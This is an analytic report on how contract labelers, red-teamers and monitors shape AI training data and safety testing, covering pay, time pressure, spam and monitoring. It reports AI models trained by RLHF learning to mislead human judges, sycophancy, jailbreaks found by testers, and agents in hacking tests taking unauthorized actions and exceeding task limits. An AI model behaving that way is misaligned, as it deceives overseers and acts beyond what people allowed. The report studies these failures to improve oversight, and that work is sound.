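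Bonuses for accuracy can improve work, at least on some tasks. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) offered randomly chosen Mechanical Turk workers extra money for good results. The bonuses improved results on tasks such as proofreading, where trying harder uncovers more mistakes, but not on tasks where effort made little difference. The experiments also suggested that workers already treat ordinary pay as partly conditional on quality, because they know the buyer may reject bad work.

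Both studies are old and used short online tasks, so a developer can't use them to estimate how many errors it would avoid by paying a vendor's staff 20% more. But they suggest that how pay is tied to the work can affect accuracy more than the amount paid.

In outsourced work, the client pays the vendor and the vendor pays the worker. Tseng and colleagues warn that paying the vendor per item may encourage speed, based on the experience of annotation managers rather than an experiment. A vendor paid per label can still pay its staff by the hour, but it then loses money on every slow worker and has good reason to hurry them.

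Many American raters work under a mixture of hourly pay and piece rates. They earn an hourly wage, but the vendor sets an average estimated time for each task and may not pay for any time beyond it. Some raters at Telus earn $14 an hour, but one who spends ten minutes on a task with five paid minutes effectively earns $7 an hour. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, the time limit restores the incentive to rush that an hourly wage should remove.

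Competition between vendors adds to the pressure. A worker at Digitive, a subcontractor on Google projects, recalled a manager telling raters at a meeting to work faster or lose their jobs, because the firm had not yet won the project. Google could also set harsh time limits for its own employees, but it would not be under pressure to win a contract.

### What American data workers report

These accounts come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. It is the full report on the survey in which 87% of 160 data workers said they got tasks they lacked the training for. The two groups ran the survey between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of the respondents. About four-fifths of all respondents were employees of vendors or staffing firms, more of them part-time than full-time, and the rest were independent contractors. The median wage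 among respondents was $15 an hour.

One in five respondents said that several times a day they got tasks they weren't adequately trained to do. Only 15% called their training highly effective, while 36% called it ineffective. Of the 69% who must meet time estimates, more than half said the estimates were often too short for them to do the task accurately.

Time pressure can lead workers to give up a task instead of labeling it wrongly. More than 60% of the workers surveyed said they sometimes skip tasks or pass them to someone else because the time estimate is too short, and 33% do so frequently every week. This is better than guessing, but it can still distort the data. Tasks that need more time than the estimate allows are likely to be the hard ones, so if nobody completes them later, the developer gets too few judgments on the items where its model most needs correcting.

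Workers also had trouble learning from their mistakes. Only 14% thought the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that did not cover many of the answers they had to rate. This sort of checking can also penalize people for correct work. An Outlier freelancer with business expertise had an answer marked down by someone without it. Managers discouraged appeals, which took effort to judge, and advised people to raise their average by doing more good work.

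The respondents had worked for their employer for a median of one year, so most were not beginners. But length of service hardly helps if the job keeps changing. One rater at GlobalLogic became skilled at judging a chatbot's accuracy and tone. Her managers then changed her work without warning, and she now does different tasks every day.

The survey can't show how common these problems are. The organizers posted it on social media and passed it around worker networks, and people with complaints were probably more likely to reply. Both organizations campaign for better conditions. It also has no comparison group of developers' own employees. The survey does document specific practices well, such as unpaid minutes and tasks outside a person's training. Economic theory and the injury research both give us reason to expect these practices to cause errors.

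### Spam and answers written by AI

Skimming is a mild form of carelessness. At worst, people submit work they have not done at all. The best-known case involves data for Google.

Inc. magazine obtained internal Scale AI documents about Bulba Experts, a project meant to supply Google with training data from specialists. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore's account of Inc.'s 2025 story, reports that freelancers flooded the project with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. The documents mention gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes". A former manager of a review queue said that clients asked for people with particular degrees but nobody verified the degrees, and that the company once moved 800 spammers into the manager's team. Some people the company removed came back using software that hid their location.

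Scale AI replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had clear safeguards to remove spam before delivery. The reply and the documents could both be right, because the documents show what workers submitted and the company was describing what clients received. Rädsch and colleagues found that a fifth of submissions on Mechanical Turk were spam. At that rate, if a filter removed 90% of the spam and no good work, about 2.4% of the delivered items would still be spam. A filter also catches gibberish more easily than a fluent explanation with a wrong answer, so the spam it misses is likely to be more harmful than the spam it removes.

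Scale AI's countermeasures were crude. Some memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from whole countries, including Kenya, Egypt, Pakistan and Venezuela, which also shut out honest workers there. The company also advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a program that estimates whether an AI wrote a text. Liang and colleagues tested seven such detectors, including ZeroGPT, in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). On average, the detectors misclassified 61% of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. Many of Scale AI's freelancers were also non-native speakers.

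Annotators' use of AI extends well beyond one vendor. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarize medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of them used a language model. A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated about 30% when workers had no instructions about using AI. Asking workers not to use it and blocking copy and paste cut this by about half. The AI-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another.

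The main danger in preference data is that workers who use the same chatbot will submit similar judgments. A developer that pays five people to compare two answers wants five separate judgments. If three of them ask the same chatbot, the developer pays three people for what is effectively one opinion. If the chatbot comes from the same family as the model in training, as it may, the feedback will also tend to favor that model's own habits.

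No recent study seems to have measured how many professional annotators do this, and the 2023 figures are a poor guide to the present because models are now far stronger. Detection has also become harder. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answered online surveys and passed 99.8% of the checks meant to expose inattentive or automated respondents. Gold tasks have the same weakness, since a good enough model will answer them correctly.

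Vendors can monitor how people work as well as check their answers. In October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over its monitoring of freelancers on Outlier. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report, says the complaints describe up to 19 trackers, some recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research group in Paris, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole work session. Such records could show whether someone typed an answer or pasted it in, but not whether the person read the answers carefully. Noyb argues that collecting the records is illegal.

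### Whether contractor law discourages training

American tax rules give data vendors a reason not to train freelancers, much as liability law did for the petrochemical plants that Rebitzer studied. The IRS guidance *Behavioral control* treats training people in how to do a job as "strong evidence" that they are employees, and continuing training as even stronger evidence. Detailed instructions and evaluation systems that measure how someone works also point to employment, while evaluation systems that measure only the result are consistent with either status. A vendor that wanted to avoid having its freelancers classified as employees would therefore reject bad labels without teaching anyone to produce better ones.

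Federal wage law uses a different test, which the U.S. Department of Labor revised in a final rule announced on November 19, according to its *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026). The test is whether workers are in business for themselves or depend economically on the company. One of the two factors with the most weight is the company's control over the work, according to WisBusiness' *New federal rule reduces ambiguity for worker classification* (2026). The department's February proposal would not count agreed deadlines and quality standards as such control, as the law firm Butler Snow explains in *Revisiting Independent Contractor Classification*. If the final rule does the same, vendors can check freelancers' work with little risk under wage law. But the rule doesn't change tax law or state law, so the tax agency's view of training still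 applies.

In California, withholding training would probably do little to help a vendor classify its workers as contractors. The state presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things: the worker is free from its control, the work is outside its usual business, and the worker runs an independent business doing that kind of work. A company that sells labeled data will struggle to prove that labeling is outside its usual business, however little training it gives.

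The lawsuits against data vendors mostly allege that the vendors control workers too closely. In December 2024 Steve McKinney, who had worked for Scale AI, sued the company in San Francisco. According to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, he alleged that it took periodic screenshots of workers' computers, cut their pay when tasks ran over its time estimates, and moved them to worse-paid projects without notice. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024), he also alleged that workers had too little time to write safety data, including possible responses to questions about self-harm and violence. Scale AI denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million to people who had worked for it in California, and the court has preliminarily approved the settlement. King & Siegel represents workers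 in such cases and has an interest in presenting the settlement as a warning to other firms.

Surge AI has faced a similar suit since May 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit*, 2025). A suit filed in Texas in May 2026 accuses Mercor of misclassifying more than 30,000 people (Koo, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*, 2026). Private suits matter more because federal enforcement has been light. The Labor Department dropped an investigation of Scale AI in May 2025 (Gazetteer SF, *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*).

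If the allegations against Scale AI are true, it supervised freelancers closely despite the legal risk. A company willing to risk taking screenshots would probably not be too cautious to offer a training course. Cost is a likelier reason for poor training. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 56% of independent contractors said they were not paid for training time, against 10% of vendors' full-time employees. A rater at the vendor WeLocalize said that employers "suggest" training instead of requiring it so that they don't have to pay for it. The law may still discourage training at other vendors, but the lawsuits so far offer little evidence of this.

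### Errors that more raters can remove

Suppose five raters each judge the same items, which have two possible labels, and each rater is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever at least three of the five are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The majority does better than any of its members, and adding raters makes it better still.

Now suppose a misleading instruction makes every rater misread the same fifth of the items. On the rest, each rater is right 87.5% of the time, so individual accuracy is still 70%. A majority vote can't be right on more than 80% of the items, even with a thousand raters.

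| Raters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, one-fifth misread by all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% |

A manager who judged the teams by agreement between raters, a common quality measure, would think the second team more reliable, although its members are no more accurate and its majority vote is worse. Two raters with independent errors agree on 58% of items, while two who misread the same fifth of the items agree on 82.5%. Paying a vendor for high agreement could therefore lead to more shared errors. The vendor's QA reviewers are also unlikely to find these errors if they work from the same instructions as the raters, as they did in the surgical-video study.

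Preference comparisons work in a similar way, except that the developer usually collects many different comparisons instead of many votes on one. Let p be the probability that a rater who reads carefully prefers answer A to answer B, and let e be the chance that carelessness flips the recorded choice. A choice of A can come from a rater who prefers A and records it correctly, or from one who prefers B and flips. The probability of seeing A chosen is then:

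q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

Subtracting one-half from both sides gives q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). As long as e is below one-half, q is above one-half exactly when p is, so random flips make the preference look weaker but don't reverse it.

For example, if 30% of raters click at random, half of their choices will be flips, so e is 0.15. When 80% of careful readers prefer A, 71% of the recorded choices will still favor A, and A's lead in the reward model's scores will shrink from about 1.4 points to 0.9. The signal has shrunk to 0.7 of its original size, and the data required grows with the inverse square of the signal (1/0.7²), so the developer needs roughly twice as many comparisons to detect the preference as clearly as before. Paying for them is expensive but fixes the problem. The calculation assumes that flips are equally likely for every pair of answers.

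### Shared tastes and answers that mislead

Labelers who skim usually go by what they can see in two minutes, such as length, neat formatting or a confident tone, rather than choosing at random. They tend to notice the same things. Low pay and time pressure may do most of their harm by leading labelers to rely on these shared cues.

Suppose skimmers give a confident answer a bonus of b points on top of its real merit. The probability that they choose answer A, which sounds confident, over B, which is more cautious, becomes:

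1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + b)))

If B is correct and deserves a lead of one point, careful readers choose A only 27% of the time. Skimmers, who give A a bonus of 1.5 points, choose it 62% of the time. With more comparisons from skimmers alone, the reward model becomes more likely to score the wrong answer higher. If careful readers and skimmers both contribute, B still scores higher until skimmers make up about 65% of the total. So a developer can tolerate some skimming even of this kind, but it can't tell from the recorded choices how close it is to the limit.

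Human raters seem to reward confidence. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models produce answers that varied in assertiveness and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. Workers found fewer factual errors in the assertive answers than expected from the researchers' own checking. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes a model more assertive.

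In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training that uses a reward model. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether the models' answers were correct, and the researchers compared these judgments with the true answers.

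Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 points for the programs. On the questions, the trained model picked out or invented supporting evidence and gave more consistent arguments for false answers. Its programs became harder to read, and some passed the simple tests a person might run but failed more thorough ones. Nobody had asked the models to deceive anyone, but the training rewarded answers that looked right, and the models could learn to produce these more easily than correct answers.

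The models in that experiment are tiny by today's standards, and developers now check programs and mathematics by machine wherever they can. The experiment also did not compare employees with outside workers, or short time limits with long ones, so it can't show how much a less hurried workforce would have helped. Its time limits do resemble those described by raters in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, some of whom get five minutes to judge an essay.

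Later evidence suggests that better terms of work would remove only part of the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users excessively. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. The users who gave those ratings were not rushing to finish paid tasks. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found the same preference in experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, where participants discussing personal conflicts rated answers that took their side as higher in quality.

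AI assistance can help raters catch errors in work that looks correct. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI trained a model to criticize computer code. The model caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with the model found about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. Their judgment therefore improved the results, provided they had time to check the model's criticism instead of accepting it.

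Developers can also test for a shared taste directly by hiding two kinds of gold comparison among the ordinary ones, some in which the confident answer is right and others in which it is wrong. If raters choose correctly 95% of the time on the first kind and 60% on the second, the gap would reveal a preference for confident answers that an overall accuracy of about 78% would hide. Repeating the test with different time limits and rates of pay would show how much of the gap comes from haste.

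## Red-teaming by employees, contractors and independent testers

A developer can check the quality of comparison work by hiding gold comparisons, whose right answers it already knows, among ordinary ones. It can't check red-teaming this way, because the point is to find failures that nobody has listed yet. The results depend on what the testers think of trying, how well they know the system and how long they have with it. Outsiders may try things that employees would not, and they have less reason to protect the product, but they usually know less about it and get less time.

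### Four kinds of outside tester

*The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) lists contracted experts, permanent employees, volunteers, crowdworkers and ordinary users among the people who test AI systems. Developers often call everyone but their employees "external", although these testers work under very different terms. The table shows the usual terms for the four main groups, but individual contracts vary.

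| Group | Who pays | Who chooses the questions | Access | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | The developer, by the task or hour | The developer, though workers may pick topics | A chat window, often to an unnamed model | The developer |
| Vendor staff | The developer, through the vendor | The client and the vendor's managers | Whatever the contract provides | The developer |
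| Individually hired experts | The developer or a vendor; some work for credits or prestige | The developer picks the field, the expert the questions | Usually an early version of the model | The developer; experts need permission |
| Independent evaluation bodies | Governments or donors; some bodies also charge developers | The body itself | Negotiated; sometimes includes versions without safeguards | The body, sometimes after the developer's review |

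Independent bodies have the most freedom, but they can lose some of it in exchange for access. METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, does not take payment from developers for its evaluations. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it read some of the model's reasoning and answered questions about training. Because METR had seen sensitive information, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report.

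### The comparison with content moderation

Gillespie, Shaw and two colleagues, all at Microsoft Research, argue in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) that AI companies' red-teaming is repeating the labor history of content moderation. Social media companies first asked their own engineers and other employees to judge harmful posts, then handed much of the work to contractors. The public learned little about who did this work or how it affected them until the arrangements were well established.

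They do not think keeping the work in-house would solve the problem. Social media employees underestimated harms to women and minorities because few of them had experienced those harms, and AI developers' staff may have similar blind spots. Employees understand how models work but may know little about the relevant languages, history or law. They also have a stake in the company's success and may not be free to refuse an assignment or raise concerns in public.

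Outside experts can fill some of these gaps. OpenAI recruited more than 50 to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023, though most came from cybersecurity or trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms. Volunteers bring even more variety. More than 2,000 people tested chatbots at the DEF CON hacking conference that year, but they relied on the developers to give them access and fix any problems they found.

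The essay reports no new data, so it doesn't measure how much employees miss. Its main example of developers moving red-teaming to data vendors, "often overseas", is a poor fit because it is an Anthropic study whose crowdworkers all lived in the United States and mostly came through Mechanical Turk. The argument about blind spots is still plausible, and the Anthropic study offers some evidence on what employees and crowdworkers each find.

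### Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 people, 307 through Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, to try to make a chatbot behave badly on topics of their own choosing. Together they made 38,961 attempts. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, or at least $15 an hour, and Upwork freelancers earned $20 an hour. The models are long obsolete, but few developers have published this much about how a crowd of testers behaves.

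About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts, or more than 600 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. This matters for coverage, since a group dominated by a few people has fewer ideas than its size suggests. We can estimate how much variety the group offered by squaring each person's share of the attempts, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the total. If 50 people split 80% of the attempts evenly and the other 274 split the rest:

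1 / (50 × 0.016² + 274 × 0.00073²) ≈ 77

The 324 workers therefore provided about as much variety as 77 people contributing equally, and probably less, because some of the busiest 50 did far more than others.

Some workers were also much better than others at drawing out harmful answers, and some wrote near-identical attempts from a template, changing a word or two. The researchers attributed this repetition to the incentive to complete as many tasks as possible, an effect that Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict.

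Better pay would have been affordable. The crowdworkers cost at least $60,000, and the whole dataset, including engineering and computing, cost at least ten times as much. Doubling the workers' pay would have added only about a tenth to the total.

Reviewers and red-teamers often disagreed about whether an attempt had succeeded. Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 conversations on a five-point scale. Fleiss's kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, was 0.32 among the reviewers and the red-teamer. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also excluded the red-teamer's rating. Anthropic had deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so some of this disagreement is what Harvey and colleagues would call ambiguity or subjectivity rather than error.

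Even perfect agreement would have meant little on technical subjects, because Anthropic did not know whether workers who asked the model for instructions for making weapons or drugs could tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. Expert testers have a clear advantage in judging such answers.

Anthropic's own staff also tested the models informally and found successful types of attack that were missing from the crowdworkers' data. None of the crowdworkers' attempts tested the models' ability to write code, although Anthropic had trained the models partly on code. But the crowdworkers also surprised the researchers, for example with some subtle attempts to obtain misinformation. The comparison suggests that knowing the system helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of employment, because the staff both knew how the models worked and were free to pursue their own ideas, while most of the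 crowdworkers earned more by moving on to the next conversation.

### Who decides what to look for

Outside testers do little to widen the range of tests if the developer tells them exactly where to look. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people involved in red-teaming in China. A government project had invited one of them, an outside risk expert, to test its chatbot. He received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them, and an employee with the same list could have done much the same.

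The wording of instructions can affect how many attacks succeed, even when the tester and the target stay the same. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote them for three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail. They ran 22,500 simulated attacks. The broadest and the most specific descriptions of a harm both produced more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Instructions that included examples also led to more successful attacks, while those that defined harm led to fewer.

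The attackers in this experiment were AI agents, so people may respond differently. A high success rate is also a poor measure of coverage, because a tester can raise it by exploiting one known weakness repeatedly. Even so, a developer that gives its employees loose instructions and its contractors narrow ones should not conclude much from the difference in what they find. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions along with the results, which would at least let readers see what no tester was asked to look for.

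### When the client would prefer fewer findings

The case for outside testers rests largely on their independence, but Ren and colleagues' interviews show that paid testers can lose it. Two interviewees worked for firms that test other companies' systems. One said that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the testers should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. The other had helped break into a weather-forecasting system and found a flaw that the defenders could not fix, and furious managers then ordered the testers to stop.

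Two interviews can't show how common this is, but a vendor hoping for more work has little reason to tell a client close to launch that its design is unsound. Eleven interviewees said red-teaming began only after developers had built the software, when serious findings were most expensive to act on.

Employees described similar pressure. A woman who tested a virtual fitting-room app said her team came under a lot of pressure because of poor early results, and joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry on safety, so that regulators would go after someone else.

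Familiarity with a system, usually an advantage for employees, may limit them in another way. A university researcher told the interviewers that testers who know how a model was built tend to look for the weaknesses its developers have already thought about. This is one person's opinion, but it fits what Gillespie and colleagues say about shared blind spots.

A developer can reverse the incentive by paying outsiders for the failures they find. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards on a whole class of forbidden requests. It later reported that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying without success. For about a week in February 2025, it let the public test an improved system that refused fewer harmless requests, and one of 339 participants succeeded. The two systems were different, so the larger number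 of participants may not be the only reason someone succeeded. But if only one person in several hundred can find a jailbreak, a small internal team could easily miss it.

However, prizes, like Outlier's all-or-nothing pay, encourage testers to look for whatever they can find quickly, so prizes work better for a well-defined target than for an open search for unknown problems. They may also leave the developer with little information about which attempts failed and why.

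### Access and time in 2025 and 2026

Independent bodies can choose their own questions and don't depend on the developer's money, but they need access to its model. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that in 2025 government researchers received Anthropic's systems at several stages of development, including non-public versions, along with internal security information. Their findings led Anthropic to change its defenses.

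The best recent example of outsiders finding a serious problem involves OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model unusually good at hacking. In April 2026, experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model's safeguards and found a universal jailbreak after six hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI's staff had either missed the flaw or not yet fixed it.

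OpenAI said that it had since dealt with the problem, and that its own external red-teaming had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. AISI, the independent body that had found the problem, was not able to test the final version properly. The repair may well have worked, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's account of checks made by testers working for the company.

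A quick retest would have offered limited reassurance anyway. Suppose that a remaining flaw takes experts 40 hours to find on average, with the same chance of success in every hour. The probability of finding it within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/40):

| Hours of testing | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|
| 6 | 14% |
| 40 | 63% |
| 120 | 95% |

The exercises and methods in Feffer and colleagues' review took from thirty minutes to two weeks. METR had access to GPT-5 for about four weeks before its release. Employees can test successive versions for months and retest after each fix, which is probably their biggest advantage over outsiders.

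Testers also need time to find behavior that appears in only a few attempts. In the summer of 2026 AISI reported on tests in which AI agents worked on hacking tasks with internet access and without the developers' usual safeguards. Ticong writes that agents took 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, and that 17 of these actions involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but a person rejected the code. If every run had the same 8% chance of including an unauthorized action, a tester with time for only ten runs would have had about a 43% chance of seeing none.

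Anthropic later raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the technical report published with those models. It attributed the change to recent disclosures about its models' behavior in hacking tests, probably including AISI's. The episode also shows that outside evaluators need strong security of their own when they switch off a capable model's safeguards and connect it to the internet. Anthropic paused some external hacking evaluations afterwards.

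AISI could not follow up on its findings before the next release because Anthropic declined to let it test Mythos 5.1 in advance. Anthropic's own tests found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. AISI had seen the earlier problem firsthand and was well placed to check this improvement while Anthropic could still change the model.

The reason for the refusal is unclear, but politics soon became a separate obstacle. In late September, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the US government wanted to examine new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British did. By October 12, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had said that AISI would keep its access before release, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). The European Union's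 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not explain what that means in practice. An evaluator with secure public funding can therefore still lose its access at short notice.

METR tested both of these Anthropic models. The system card for Mythos 5, like the later one, reports that METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's own view that the model remained well below the company's engineers in AI research. This is useful evidence because METR had no product to sell, but its value depends on whether METR had enough access and time to reach a different conclusion.

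AISI, an outside tester, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still sometimes went beyond its task even when its instructions made the limits explicit, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. The model writes shorter, more compressed reasoning than its predecessor, which gives testers less to examine. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. A clean result from outside testers does not establish this either, especially if they had only a few days.

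### Strain on testers and the support they get

Red-teamers may have to think like a harasser or a trafficker, get the most harmful answers they can from a model and write them up. For *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate content, label data or red-team, and interviewed 22. *AURA* describes poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and moral injury (distress at having acted against one's own values). Only nine of the survey respondents did any red-teaming, and more than three-quarters were full-time employees, so the study can't show whether contractors suffer more.

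Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that helping to produce disturbing material causes a different strain from looking at it. They cite a virtual-reality experiment in which people showed signs of stress while giving electric shocks to a character they knew was not real. Their case rests mostly on comparisons with actors, therapists, war photographers and content moderators rather than on new data about red-teamers. They recommend time for debriefing, more varied assignments and support groups open to workers from different companies. Such groups would matter most to contract workers, who may lack the benefits that make therapy affordable and often have no regular colleagues to talk to.

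Anthropic's 2022 study shows that support can differ even between two groups of freelancers on the same project. The company warned everyone about the content, encouraged breaks and let people avoid topics that upset them. It used only Upwork freelancers to review other people's conversations, which was potentially more distressing. It paid these reviewers by the hour, gave them a shared chat channel with the researchers and let them preview and skip conversations. In a survey, their average rating for feeling upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. The survey was optional and only 15 people answered, so it may have missed anyone who disliked the work enough to stop.

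A regular job does not guarantee good support, either. Most of the companies covered in Ren and colleagues' interviews offered no formal psychological help. One employee said managers gradually gave all the testing for AI-generated pornography to women after men on her team complained about it or left. Gillespie and colleagues note that employees with access to counseling programs may be too worried about performance targets or job security to use them. They also warn against assuming that nobody needed a therapist because nobody asked for one.

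Letting testers avoid distressing topics is humane, but it can reduce what a red team covers. Child abuse, self-harm and sexual exploitation were among the less common subjects in the sample of conversations that Anthropic's reviewers categorized. Testers may have avoided these subjects or not thought of them. A developer that wants these subjects tested has to assign them to someone, preferably a trained person who can stop without losing pay and who keeps access to counseling after the project ends.

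## Contract workers as monitors

Monitors have to find dangerous conversations among thousands of harmless ones, whereas red-teamers create the cases they want to examine. Monitors can fail for a long time before anyone notices, because a dangerous conversation they dismiss looks the same in the records as a harmless one.

### Rare problems in a long queue

Christopher Gray reviewed Facebook posts in Dublin for a vendor called CPL. His target was 600 to 800 items per eight-hour shift, according to Barrett's *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020). Suppose 100 people review AI conversations at a similar pace, 700 each per shift. The table shows how many real problems they would encounter and how many they would miss.

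| Real problems in the queue | One reviewer meets | 100 reviewers meet, per shift | Missed at a 10% miss rate | Missed at a 20% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7 per shift | 700 | 70 | 140 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 every three shifts | 70 | 7 | 14 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 every 14 shifts | 7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The bottom row is realistic for unfiltered messages. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Software that flags suspicious conversations raises the share of real problems in the review queue, but reviewers never see the problems it fails to flag.

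Reviewers also raise false alarms. If those in the middle row miss 20% of the real problems and wrongly escalate 2% of the harmless conversations, they pass on 56 real problems and about 1,400 false alarms per shift. Only one in 26 escalations is real, so the people who receive them may start to skim.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search images of simulated luggage for targets. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

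Airport screeners rarely find firearms. According to GAO's *Long-Standing Problems Impair Airport Screeners' Performance* (2000), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, about 18,000 screeners found 1,570 firearms in 1999. At that rate, a screener would find one firearm about every 11 years on average.

Real problems are too rare for monitors to learn much from them or for managers to judge monitors by them. If one conversation in 10,000 has a problem, a reviewer sees about 16 problems in a working year. A reviewer who misses 10% will overlook one or two, and one who misses 20% will overlook about three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Airports get around this by projecting pictures of guns and bombs onto X-ray screens and recording whether the screener reacts. A manager who planted five invented conversations per shift would have 100 results after 20 shifts, enough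 to tell a 20% miss rate from 5%, though not from 15%. Planted cases also keep reviewers expecting to find something, but they test only for problems the manager has already thought of.

### Airport screeners before 2001

Until 2001, U.S. airlines were responsible for screening passengers, and most hired security companies to do it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested the screeners by sending agents through checkpoints with guns and other test objects. Screeners missed 13% of the objects in 1978 and about 20% in 1987. The FAA began withholding its results in 1997, but it admitted they were unsatisfactory.

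Few airport screeners stayed long enough to become good at the job. Turnover at 19 large airports averaged 126% in the year to April 1999. One airport trained 993 screeners over about a year and employed only 142 of them at the end. Many screening companies at the largest airports paid new screeners $6 an hour or less, and at one airport a fast-food restaurant paid new staff more than the screening company did. The FAA required 12 hours of classroom training and 40 hours on the job.

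GAO attributed screeners' poor detection to turnover, low pay, inadequate training and monotonous work. Contracting alone doesn't explain these conditions. U.S. airlines generally relied on contractors, yet annual turnover ranged from 37% in Honolulu to 416% in St. Louis. Security companies also commonly staffed checkpoints in the other countries GAO visited (Belgium, Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom), but turnover there was about 50% or lower, and most of these countries paid and trained screeners better.

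In a joint test, screeners from one of the five countries found objects at more than twice the American rate, so the Americans must have found fewer than half the objects. GAO could not name the country or show which difference explained the result. One reason may be that contractors in the other countries answered to the government or the airport, while those in the United States answered to the airlines, which paid them and wanted passengers at the gate on time.

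The FAA's reporting also made performance appear to improve when it had not. The agency combined results from tests with standard objects and tests with imitation bombs, which were harder to spot, and in 1999 it ran more of the easy tests. If screeners find 80% of easy objects and 30% of hard ones, an even mix gives a detection rate of 55%. With four easy tests for every hard one, the rate rises to 70%. An AI developer that raised the share of obvious test cases in its reviewers' queues would see the same false improvement.

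### Private and federal screeners on the same terms

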